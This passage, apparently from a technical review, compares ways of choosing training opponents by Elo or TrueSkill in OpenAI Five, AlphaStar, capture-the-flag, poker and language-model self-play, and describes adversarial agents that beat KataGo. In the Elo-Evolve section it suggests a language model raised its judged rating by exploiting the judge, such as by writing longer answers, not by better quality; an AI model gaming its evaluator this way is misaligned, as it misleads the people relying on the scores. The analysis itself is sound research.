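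The rating influenced training through the team's decisions. To compare training settings, the team counted how many policy updates a run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating. Increasing the batch size eightfold brought the agent to a rating of 175 about 2.5 times sooner. The rating of a second agent, trained from scratch, fell when the agent began to use Divine Rapier, an item that players drop when they die and opponents can pick up. The team repeated the experiment without the item, and the rating continued to rise.

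Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, so a difference in rating was not always meaningful. By TrueSkill's formulas, 750 games against opponents of known skill leave an uncertainty of only about 0.3 points. Most of the variation therefore came from training, and playing more rating games would not have reduced it.

The second agent eventually beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. If a lead of 8.3 points means an 80% win rate, that is a lead of about 20 points, well outside the 10-point range that Berner and colleagues used for rating games. Games against the strongest reference agent could no longer measure the second agent's rating precisely. Berner and colleagues had the same problem throughout the project, and they added stronger reference agents whenever their agent became too strong for the old ones.

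The reward did not use TrueSkill. A win earned each hero 5 points, with further rewards for events such as destroying buildings and collecting gold. The developers then subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward, so any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other. This subtraction did not correct for the opponent's strength, so a hero could still expect a positive reward against a weak past version and about zero against the latest one.

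### Capture the flag and survival by Elo

Jaderberg and colleagues had already given ratings a much larger role in 2018. Their 30 agents learned at the same time and played in teams of two against other members of the population, never against frozen copies. Each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games.

To set up a game, the program picked one agent at random and gave every other agent the weight

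exp(−(x − 0.5)²/(2s²))

where x is the probability, according to Elo, that the first agent beats the other, and s = 1/6. It then drew three agents according to these weights and divided the four players into teams at random. The rule therefore chose teammates as well as opponents.

The weight is highest for an agent of equal rating. It falls to 20% of that maximum when Elo predicts an 80% win rate and to 3% when it predicts 95%. The table applies the rule to the four opponents from the previous section, assuming Elo predicts the win rates correctly. The capture the flag percentages are for the first draw.

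| Agent's win rate | f_var | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 26% | 14% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 20% | 26% | 14% |

Both rules favour even games, but the capture-the-flag rule does so more strongly. It still gives the most one-sided pairings about 1% of the maximum weight, so agents of very different strength meet occasionally. Those games help keep ratings comparable across the whole population.

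Because a team game does not directly show which of two agents is better, Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings and applied the usual Elo formula to the difference between the two teams' ratings. If one agent leads another by 100 points, a team of two copies of the first leads two copies of the second by 200 points and should win 76% of the time. The sum leaves out how well particular teammates work together. Random team assignment spreads this effect over many partners but does not correct for it.

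The program also used Elo to decide which agents to overwrite. At intervals, it compared each agent with another member of the population by using Elo to predict a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. It could then replace the weaker agent's policy with the stronger agent's, along with the weights that turned game events into rewards and training settings such as the learning rate. Each copied reward weight or training setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, with a separate rule for one setting that controlled the agent's memory. After a change, the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

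The threshold for replacement is unclear. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the losing agent copied the better one if an agent's estimated win probability was "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would include nearly equal pairs. They may have meant that the better agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning. A lead of 74 Elo points would then be enough, because the gap doubles when each team consists of two copies of the same agent.

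Elo was useful here because win rates would have been a poor measure of the agents' strength. Jaderberg and colleagues define the goal of the outer loop as winning games under the matchmaking rule. That rule keeps most games close, so a strong agent and a weak one could both win about half of theirs. Elo adjusts for the difference in opponents. Because beating easy opponents earns few rating points, Elo also reduces the danger, raised at the end of the previous section, that an outer loop rewards an agent for meeting them.

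This protection depends on accurate ratings, and the system used the same ratings to arrange the games that updated them. If the agents beat one another in cycles, the pairings would affect their ratings and therefore which of them survived. An agent that beat the leaders but lost to many others could have a low rating and be replaced. Unlike AlphaStar's league, the system had no archive of frozen players to preserve such an agent's strategy. Replacement also creates near-copies, which can raise the ratings of agents that beat them.

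Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity as a limitation. They also call population-based training greedy because it copies whichever agent is ahead now, even though a weaker one might have become better with more training.

The rating also affected the reward indirectly. Agents learned from 13 kinds of game event, such as capturing a flag or being hit by an opponent, and each agent had its own weights for them. Because Elo determined which agents others copied, it also determined which weights spread. During training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag fell, while the reward for hitting an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled. This differs from a rating-adjusted reward because no agent's reward was calculated from Elo ratings.

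For their progress chart, Jaderberg and colleagues calculated new Elo ratings from separate tournaments. The players included people, scripted bots and agent snapshots from different stages of training, in randomly formed teams. The researchers fixed one bot's rating at 1,000 as an anchor.

### Recent systems with the same designs

Researchers still use these methods in 2026, often in combination. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains an agent on two small forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc, and uses Elo ratings to choose which opponents to keep. Its league has a fixed number of places for past versions of the agent. At intervals, the current agent plays every member, and if its rating is higher than that of the lowest-rated member, it takes that member's place. The scheme is adapted from AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker agent. Unlike the capture-the-flag agents, the learning agent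 itself is never at risk of being replaced.

They also weight each Elo update by the winning margin. This can change the ranking, because a poker player may win most hands and still lose money. For example, a player who wins one chip in 70% of hands and loses four chips in the other 30% loses half a chip per hand on average, but ordinary Elo would put this player 147 points ahead of the opponent.

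If the weight simply multiplies Elo's usual correction, the ratings settle where

average of m(S − E) = 0

where m is the margin, S is the result and E is the expected score. The expected score then equals the player's share of all the chips that change hands. In the example, this is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.2) = 37%, which puts the player about 94 points behind. The ranking now matches the aim of winning chips. The drawback is that a few large pots, which may depend on lucky cards, can count for more than many ordinary hands.

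Keeping only the highest-rated members of the league causes another problem for this project. Murgoci and colleagues want an agent that wins as much as possible from flawed players, but such a league removes those players. They therefore supplemented the league with hand-written strategies that have common faults, such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously, and with a buffer of past versions of the agent. The buffer also makes deletion from the league less harmful, because it may still contain an awkward opponent that the league removed for its low rating.

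Their agent won about 1.0 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the standard unit of betting) against the hand-written strategies in Leduc, while an agent trained only in an AlphaHoldem-style league won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. We can't tell from this comparison whether the new Elo rule helped, because the better agent also trained against the additional opponents and had a network that took the record of earlier hands as input.

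The fighting-game project FootsiesGym keeps OpenAI Five's 80% share of ordinary self-play but replaces that system's quality scores with AlphaStar's PFSP. It therefore samples opponents based on current estimates of the win rate instead of a running total of past wins.

Elo-Evolve, the language-model project from the previous section, is closer to the capture-the-flag run because it favours opponents with similar ratings. This preference is slightly weaker at Elo-Evolve's middle temperature, where the evenly matched opponent in the table would get 60% of the games instead of 70%. The larger difference is that only one model improves in Elo-Evolve, whereas the capture-the-flag agents all learned together. Elo-Evolve uses ratings to choose which fixed set of answers that model competes with next.

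## Controlled comparisons of ways to choose opponents

A strong final agent is weak evidence that its opponents were chosen well, because each of these projects also had its own rewards, networks and computing budget. A few research teams have trained agents several times, changing mainly the opponents between runs. Most used StarCraft II, and others used simulated badminton or language models.

### Current opponents and past ones

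Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways to choose opponents in a reduced version of AlphaStar's training. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, without exploiters, for 10^10 steps per run. At the full system's speed of about 50,000 steps per second, each run would take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the main run.

The comparisons used two measures. The first, test Elo, rated the trained agents against 57 separate test agents. Seventeen of these followed hand-picked strategies, and the other 40 were the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters that the full league had produced for Protoss. On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and StarCraft's built-in Elite bot is rated 603. The second was the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. It falls when an agent forgets how to beat an old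 version.

| Opponents during training | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | about 70% |
| All past versions equally often | 1143 | about 70% |

Self-play alone rated 21 points below the mix, which on AlphaStar's scale gives the mix a 52% chance of winning. The two methods differed much more on the second measure. The self-play agent's worst result averaged 46%, so for much of its training at least one of its old versions probably beat it more often than not.

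Test Elo did not reveal this for two reasons. First, the test agents did not include the agent's own past versions, so forgetting lowered the rating only if a test agent happened to play in a way the agent had forgotten how to beat. Second, a rating averages over many opponents. Suppose an agent beats each of 57 equally rated test agents 75% of the time. If its win rate against one of them drops to 46%, its average win rate falls by half a percentage point and its Elo by about six points. Four such weaknesses would lower its Elo by only about 25 points.

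The other two rows help to separate the effects of each component. All three methods that used past versions kept the lowest win rate near 70%, whether or not they favoured difficult opponents. PFSP's weighting seems to have made learning faster, since PFSP alone finished 130 points above uniform sampling. Adding self-play to PFSP brought another 267 points, enough for a 75% win rate. The mix matched the rating of the agent trained only through self-play, even though only half of its games were self-play.

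Opponent choice was not the largest influence on the result. When Vinyals and colleagues removed human data from training, test Elo fell to 149.

Ding (2026), in *ShuttleArena*, tested how far back a pool of past opponents should reach. The agents played single rallies in a simulated badminton game. For the first 3 million steps, they trained against a pool of six saved copies, strongly favoring the newest. Training then split into two branches. One kept the same rule, and the other played 70% of its games against older copies (somewhat favoring the more recent ones), 20% against copies saved since the split, and 10% against scripted opponents.

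The branch that favoured the newest copies stopped improving at around 3 million steps, while the broader one kept improving until 5 or 6 million. Ding repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which change the chance events in training. Individual runs varied, but the average difference was clear. Both branches started from the same agent, so early luck could not favour either rule.

In the second branch, the age of the opponents changed and the share of scripted opponents also doubled, from 5% to 10%, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra games against scripted opponents.

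Ding fitted Elo ratings only after training, using 200 rallies per pairing. With that many rallies, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Pooling the results against 30 opponents reduces the margin to about 1.3 points, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

The badminton result suggests that training against a narrow range of opponents may do little harm at first and more later. If so, AlphaStar's two-day runs probably understate the harm of using self-play alone.

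### Adding exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the league's composition in the same reduced setting. They started with main agents alone, then added main exploiters and finally league exploiters.

| League | Main agents' test Elo | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

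Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. The score is the first league's expected result when a player is drawn from each league, using probabilities that form a Nash equilibrium between the two leagues. Two equally strong leagues score 50% each.

This measure is much more sensitive to a gap in a league than an average is. Suppose league A has one player, which beats one of league B's two players 90% of the time and loses to the other 90% of the time. A's average win rate is 50%, but B's best choice is always the second player, so A scores 10%. If A adds a player with the opposite results, A's score rises to 50%, although its original player has not improved.

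Adding players to a league can never lower this score against the same opposition, because the league's mix can always exclude them. Part of the rise from 6% to 62% may therefore come directly from the exploiters' own games. The 284-point rise in the main agents' rating is better evidence that exploiters are useful as training partners. With a gain of that size, the final agents would beat the original ones about 76% of the time.

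Even that figure warrants some caution, for two reasons. First, the test agents included 20 league exploiters, so main agents that had trained with league exploiters may have met similar play in training. Second, each exploiter in AlphaStar has its own training hardware. If every agent in these tests trained for 10^10 steps, the leagues with exploiters used several times as much computation as the main agents alone. The comparison does not show what main agents would have achieved with the same extra computation.

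In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far fewer resources, processing training data at about one thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. Their agents played only Zerg against Zerg. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several repetitions, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

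One cause was the rule that resets exploiters to a network that imitates human play. AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive again before the next reset. With the smaller budget, training exploiters for the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days per attempt. Shorter attempts produced exploiters that could hardly catch up with the main agent.

Han and colleagues replaced them with eight exploiters that could continue from earlier attempts. At each restart, an exploiter continued from a past version that beat the main agent 20% to 50% of the time and that no later exploiter had already continued. If several qualified, it used the one closest to 50%, and if none did, it returned to its starting network. Like f_var, this rule favours even match-ups, but it determines which exploiter to train further rather than which opponent to play. Six of the eight exploiters started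 from networks adjusted to imitate a particular unit or strategy.

After a week of training, the new league as a whole performed only slightly better than the copied one, but its main agents performed clearly better when Han and colleagues compared them separately. The main agents' gain is more convincing than a gain for the whole league, which could come just from having more exploiters to choose from.

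The experiment supports using more varied exploiters, but it cannot isolate the effect of the restart rule because the new exploiters also used additional human data and each had 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. Han and colleagues also tested a penalty for moving too far from the previous saved copy of an agent. Adding it to the new league significantly improved the performance of both the main agents and the league, with no further change to the opponents.

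One exploiter design that was left out of the final league produced near-copies. Its exploiters always restarted from the past exploiter that did best against the main agent. When the training periods were too short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies entered the league in quick succession, and the main agent's value estimates changed sharply. This fits the earlier PFSP calculation, in which every copy of a difficult opponent adds to that opponent's share of the games.

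### When exploiters stop winning

Vinyals and colleagues took the decline of AlphaStar's main exploiters as a sign that the main agents were robust, while Han and colleagues concluded that the exploiters' computing power would be better used elsewhere. A later comparison suggests that the exploiters may have missed weaknesses the main agents still had.

In that comparison, Huang, Wu and colleagues (*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*) gave exploiters specific strategies to try. The original exploiters could explore any strategy, an approach that becomes less effective as the main agent improves. Some of the new exploiters started from a copy of the main agent and followed the strategies with which it was winning most often. Others started from the network that imitates people and followed strategies the main agent had not yet learned to carry out.

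Huang and colleagues trained five versions of the league for five days each with the same computing resources. One was their reimplementation of AlphaStar. Another gave its exploiters strategies at random, to test whether choosing those strategies carefully mattered. They also tried opponent modelling, in which an agent learns to infer the hidden parts of its opponent's strategy and receives a reward for useful scouting. The table shows each main agent's lowest win rate against the main agents from the other versions.

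| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Reimplemented AlphaStar | 6% |
| AlphaStar with randomly chosen strategies for exploiters | 12% |
| AlphaStar with selected strategies for exploiters | 21% |
| AlphaStar with opponent modelling | 19% |
| Selected strategies and opponent modelling | 50% |

Giving exploiters a strategy helped, and choosing the strategy carefully helped more. But opponent modelling alone helped almost as much as the carefully chosen strategies, even though it didn't change the types of opponent. A main agent can lose because it has never practised against a strategy or because it doesn't recognise the strategy it is facing, and better exploiters mainly address the first problem.

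The full system and the reimplemented AlphaStar also trained for ten days each. Huang and colleagues then tested both main agents against every saved player from the two leagues, with 100 games per pairing.

| Measure | Reimplemented AlphaStar | Huang and colleagues' league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

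The averages differ by 14 percentage points and the lowest win rates by 43. The agent with the 70% average still lost 99 games out of 100 to at least one player. The two scores in the last row are a single result, since the two leagues played each other and their scores must add up to 100%.

The reimplemented AlphaStar's own exploiters had gradually lost their advantage over its main agent during training. The reimplementation's 1% result shows that this decline was poor evidence of robustness. It is hard to tell from results against a league's own exploiters whether the main agent has few weaknesses or the exploiters have stopped finding them.

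The original AlphaStar may have suffered less from this. It used 256 specialised processor cores for each learning agent, where Huang and colleagues used 64 GPUs, and it trained more than four times as long. The test also matched each main agent against some unfamiliar opponents from the other league. The AlphaStar agent probably faced the harder ones, because Huang and colleagues' exploiters had higher Elo ratings than AlphaStar's.

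Exploiters can also improve without any change in matchmaking. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, changed the reward that an exploiter receives. In a zero-sum game, a position that is good for the main agent is bad for the exploiter, and the main agent already has an estimate of how good each position is. After each move, the exploiter receives

r − αγ × (the main agent's estimate for its best next action)

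where r is the ordinary reward from the game, γ is the usual discount on future rewards, and α controls how much the estimate counts. The second term disappears when the game ends. The exploiter therefore gets some information after every move instead of waiting for the result.

This estimate depends on what the exploiter does, unlike the expected score in the reward S − E, so subtracting the estimate can change which policy is best. Bairamian and colleagues accept that risk because they use the reward only for exploiters. They also shift the extra term so it is never positive, which makes an exploiter less likely to collect reward by prolonging the game.

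The experiments compared learners that faced the same fixed opponent for the same amount of time. In tic-tac-toe and Connect 4, learning was faster with the new reward than with a reward for the result alone. In Connect 4, a learner that relied entirely on the opponent's estimates failed, with an average score of about −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimates were too inaccurate to replace the result but still useful alongside it. In the Atari game Boxing, the new reward again did better than a reward for the result alone, but worse than a simple reward of one point per punch landed.

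These tests show that two leagues with identical matchmaking could produce very different opponents if their exploiters learned at different speeds, though they don't show which opponent to choose. Comparisons of league designs also need to hold the exploiters' learning speed constant, which neither the experiments by Han and colleagues nor those by Huang and colleagues did.

### Choosing a language model's opponents by rating

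Unlike the StarCraft comparisons, Zhao and colleagues' Elo-Evolve used Elo to choose opponents. A language model with 7 billion parameters earned a reward each time a judge model preferred its answer to that of one of three fixed opponents.

The learner started with a rating of 1,350. Zhao and colleagues assigned the opponents ratings of 1,400, 1,700 and 2,000, based on their size and estimated ability. The published algorithm updates only the learner's rating after each batch, so the opponents' ratings stay at these initial guesses.

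The published sampling probabilities fit this reading. At the middle temperature, T = 200, the formula initially gives the three opponents 79%, 18% and 4% of the games. When the learner reaches a rating of 1,700, the second opponent gets 69%. At 2,000, the shares are 4%, 18% and 79%. Zhao and colleagues report almost the same shares, with the first opponent starting at 78%, the second peaking at 70% and the third finishing at 78%.

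The system therefore trains the learner in three stages. The guessed ratings fix the order of the opponents, and the learner's results determine how quickly it moves through them. The matchmaking stops adapting once the learner's rating passes 2,000, because every extra point increases all three rating gaps equally. The learner finished above that threshold, at about 2,300.

Zhao and colleagues compared this method with training against one opponent throughout, and with training without opponents, using scores from a separate reward model. They tested the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that controls for length. The model began with a win rate of 33.35%, or 33.59% when controlled for length.

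| Opponent during training | Win rate, step 500 | Length-controlled, step 100 | Length-controlled, step 300 | Length-controlled, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward model) | 49.01% | 34.95% | 33.23% | 37.41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.64% | 37.18% | 37.52% | 35.72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.20% | 35.11% | 34.98% | 35.84% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.18% | 36.18% | 34.46% | 35.55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.46% | 35.90% | 32.63% | 34.26% |
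| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.83% | 36.22% | 35.41% | 31.86% |
| Chosen by Elo from 14B, 32B and Qwen3-8B | 51.18% | 36.07% | 35.02% | 38.03% |

At step 500, choosing opponents by Elo tied with training against the best fixed opponent on the ordinary win rate. It was 2.5 percentage points ahead on the length-controlled rate, but only 0.6 points ahead of training with no opponent. Both leads are smaller than the gains within single runs between steps 300 and 500, when the length-controlled rate rose by 3.0 points with Elo selection and by 4.2 points with the reward model.

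Training against the weakest opponent, which had 1.5 billion parameters, produced the highest length-controlled win rates at steps 100 and 300. If evenly matched opponents are best, this opponent should have worked poorly, because it was smaller than the learner. Ordinary win rates were much lower than with the other opponents, so the model may have learned less about writing the long answers that judges like.

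The reward rule could have contributed to this. To discourage needless length, Zhao and colleagues gave no reward for an answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's. If the small model wrote shorter answers, models playing against it had a stricter length limit. The choice of opponent therefore also affects the length limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of opponent strength.

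A fair test of rating-based selection also has to separate its effect from that of variety, since a model with three opponents trains against a wider range of answers than a model with one. The closest control is the run at T = 2,000, which chose among the same three opponents almost evenly. Its weaker results are better evidence for selecting by rating than any comparison with a fixed opponent, although they may still depend on how the guessed ratings ranked the opponents.

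### The late fall on MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, the Elo-selected model scored 8.03 at step 100 and 8.04 at step 300, then fell to 7.82 at step 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this fall, like the AlpacaEval fall at T = 20, to the learner adapting to a weaker opponent, because Qwen3-8B had become the main opponent and had itself declined from 8.15 to 7.86.

The paper's results table contradicts this. The scores of 8.15 and 7.86 belong to the model that trained against Qwen3-8B, not to Qwen3-8B. In any case, the opponent's stored answers could not have become weaker.

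The drop in MT-Bench scores more likely came from something that most of the runs shared, such as the prompts or the length of training, than from the switch to Qwen3-8B. In the same table, seven of the nine trained models scored lower at step 500 than at step 300, including the one trained without an opponent. One stayed the same and one improved slightly. The largest drop, from 8.13 to 7.76, was in the run whose only opponent was the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The differences are small, so chance may also have played a part.

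The judge may also be a source of error. Zhao and colleagues tested it on pairs of creative-writing answers that experts had scored from 1 to 5. When the experts' scores differed by one point, the judge chose the higher-scored answer only 55% of the time. Its highest accuracy at any score gap was 64%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the learner's final rating. To reach 2,300 against opponents rated 2,000 or below, the learner had to win roughly 85% of its comparisons with the highest-rated opponent. If the judge was as unreliable on the training prompts as on creative writing, the learner could not have won that often through better answers alone. It may have found features that won comparisons regardless of quality.

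Longer responses are an obvious possible explanation for the rise in Elo rating, even with the 300-word limit. By step 500, the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate had risen by 18 points, but the length-controlled rate had risen by only 4. The Elo rating measures success with one judge, so a learner can raise it by adapting to that judge as well as by becoming better than its opponents.

### Repeated runs, small pools and shared yardsticks

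Most of these comparisons give one result per method, so we don't know how much results vary between runs. AlphaStar's 21-point Elo difference between self-play and the mix could easily be variation like that which Berner and colleagues saw between identical OpenAI Five runs. Its 25-point difference in the lowest win rate is harder to explain this way.

Even five repeats are not many. If two rules were equally good, all five pairs of runs would still favour the same rule one time in 16. Ding's experiment provides stronger evidence than that calculation suggests, because it also measures how far apart the branches are. But it covers only one small game, and its broader rule changed several things at once.

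Small pools can also make an agent's worst case look better than it is, because adding an opponent can only lower the agent's lowest win rate or leave it unchanged. Huang and colleagues' 44% is the worst result against the players in two leagues, and a new strategy could do better against the agent.

Chance, by contrast, lowers the measured minimum. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of winning each game against each of 50 opponents. With 100 games per opponent, its lowest measured win rate will typically be about 39%, because some opponent will be lucky. Chance cannot explain a result of 1%, but it makes moderate differences between lowest win rates hard to interpret.

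The choice of test opponents can also favour one method. Some of AlphaStar's test opponents came from its own league, and Huang and colleagues tested their agents against the two leagues that had trained them. Ding's published win-rate matrix uses 30 checkpoints from a single training history, half of them saved after the switch to broader sampling. If the five-seed comparison used a similar pool, agents from the broader branch may have had more training against the styles in the test.

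Using Elo as the main measure of success also biases comparisons. A league that chooses opponents by Elo might produce an agent that does well on average against players of similar rating but loses badly to a few of them. Reporting only Elo would hide most of this weakness, as Elo hid forgetting in AlphaStar's self-play runs.

None of these experiments directly compares matchmaking by Elo with matchmaking by win rates from a payoff matrix. The cleanest test would train a league under each rule, with the same agents, computing budget and number of repeats. It would then freeze the final agents and train new opponents to beat them.

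## Tests of highly rated agents by outside opponents

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the capture-the-flag agents all played against people from outside the training pool, and did about as well as their ratings suggested. In Go, however, researchers trained new opponents specifically to beat one frozen program, and it lost to them despite its high rating.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

Battle.net, the online service for playing StarCraft II, gives each player a rating called MMR, which works much like Elo, and uses it to choose opponents. Vinyals and colleagues entered AlphaStar under anonymous accounts at three stages of training. The agents that had only learned to imitate people ranked above 84% of human players on average. AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% after 27 days of league training and ranked above 99.8% of players after 44 days, so the rise in its internal Elo rating reflected a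 real gain against people.

For the final agents, the team calculated the rating that best fit the 30 results for each race. They used the ladder's own formula, in which a player with a lead of d points wins with a probability of about Φ(d/568), so a 200-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. The ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. To check the method, they applied it to 200 games by a professional player and got 6,334, close to his average Battle.net rating of 6,336.

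AlphaStar's win rate also rose with its rating lead over its opponents much as the formula predicts, which is good evidence that a single rating described its results against people on the ladder. But a rating based on 30 games has a standard error of at least 130 points, so the 227-point gap between the Protoss and Terran agents could easily be due to chance.

Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study it. AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games of the midpoint test, so the team stopped that test while the rating was still rising.

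A weakness that few players knew how to exploit would probably not have shown up either. Suppose one player in 1,000 knew a strategy that always beat AlphaStar. The final agents played 90 games, so they would have had a 91% chance of never meeting such a player.

### Opponents who could play again

OpenAI let the public challenge OpenAI Five openly. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting games that people abandoned as wins. Even if half of its wins had come from abandoned games, it would have lost only just over 1% of the rest. (The 99.4% is a share of games, although Vinyals and colleagues describe it as a share of online players.)

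Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. These totals don't show whether the repeat winners had found a weakness in the agent or were strong teams that played many games. A team that had found a reliable way to win would hardly change the overall win rate, since ten wins are only 0.14% of the games.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested repeated play more directly by having two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, play continuously against the same pair of capture-the-flag agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. If a draw counts as half a win, this puts them about 160 Elo points behind the agents.

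People had done worse in the main tournament, where teams of two experienced players captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. A human player beat two agents only with another agent as a teammate, and then only 5% of the time. The testers may have done better because of practice, greater skill or both. Their result is also only a lower limit on how exploitable the agents were, because other people, or the same people with more time, might have found a better strategy.

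### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

A learning program can practise against a frozen agent for far longer than twelve hours. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program this way against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

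The new opponent, called an adversary, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To do this, it must be able to run the network on any position, but it doesn't need access to the network's parameters.

The adversary started from a random network and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions of KataGo that did not search. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. Once it could beat the newest one, they gradually increased KataGo's search and raised the required win rate to 75%. This schedule kept the games close enough to learn from, as did the easier opponents that AlphaStar's main exploiters faced after a reset.

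The first adversary exploited a detail of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the team stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost every game.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected version. In Go, players capture a connected group of stones by surrounding it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

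| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a correct move in each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

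### A novice that beats the champion

The adversary is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. During those games, the adversary still predicted its opponent's moves as if it were facing KataGo. This may have weakened it, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

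KataGo is far stronger than any person. "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that with 512 visits it would have a rating of about 4,500, on a scale where the top human player had 3,845. The adversary trained against KataGo won 97.3% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which implies an Elo rating more than 600 points above KataGo's at that setting. But the adversary also loses to amateurs, which implies a rating near the bottom of the scale.

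An invented example shows how little losing to one adversary can change KataGo's rating. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 equally strong ordinary players, and KataGo beats each in 95% of games, which puts its rating 511 points above theirs. Now add an adversary that loses to each ordinary player in 95% of games but beats KataGo in 97%. If every pair plays equally often, KataGo's rating falls by less than four points. The best-fitting ratings predict that KataGo beats the adversary in 99.7% of games, but it wins only 3%.

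The spinning-top picture from the section on mathematical results suggests that Elo should usually pick the right favourite when two players differ greatly in strength. These games are an extreme exception. The pattern may still hold for opponents that learn to play well against everyone, but a much higher rating gives an agent little protection against an opponent that has learned to beat it specifically.

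The adversary's skill was quite specific to its target. After further training against a newer KataGo network, it won only 56% of games against the older one, down from 97.3%. But other Go programs shared the weakness. Without extra training, the original adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which almost never lose to people.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

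KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

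Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, with these results:

| Defended program | KataGo-style search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
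| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new kind of attack. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing power as training the KataGo network it beat. The other adversaries in the table all used some form of the ring attack.

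The nine-round defence resembles a very small league, with one main agent and one exploiter. In each round, Tseng and colleagues first trained KataGo on 82% self-play games and 18% games against the latest frozen adversary. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it again. With enough search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so a payoff matrix would have shown steady progress.

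That progress did not carry over to new attacks. The 81% result came from an adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo and had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program. The adversary from the last round, which produced the 42% result, had used 26%. Human players find these attacks very similar and about equally easy to stop, but KataGo did not learn a general defence.

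One reason may be that training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many different attacks KataGo could practise against. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate a wider range of attacks with less computing power.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network might not recognise large rings of stones because it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Researchers therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly, but it still lost to the ring attack. Since both programs learned by self-play, the training method is now a more likely cause than the network. Playing only against copies of itself may not lead a program to explore such positions enough.

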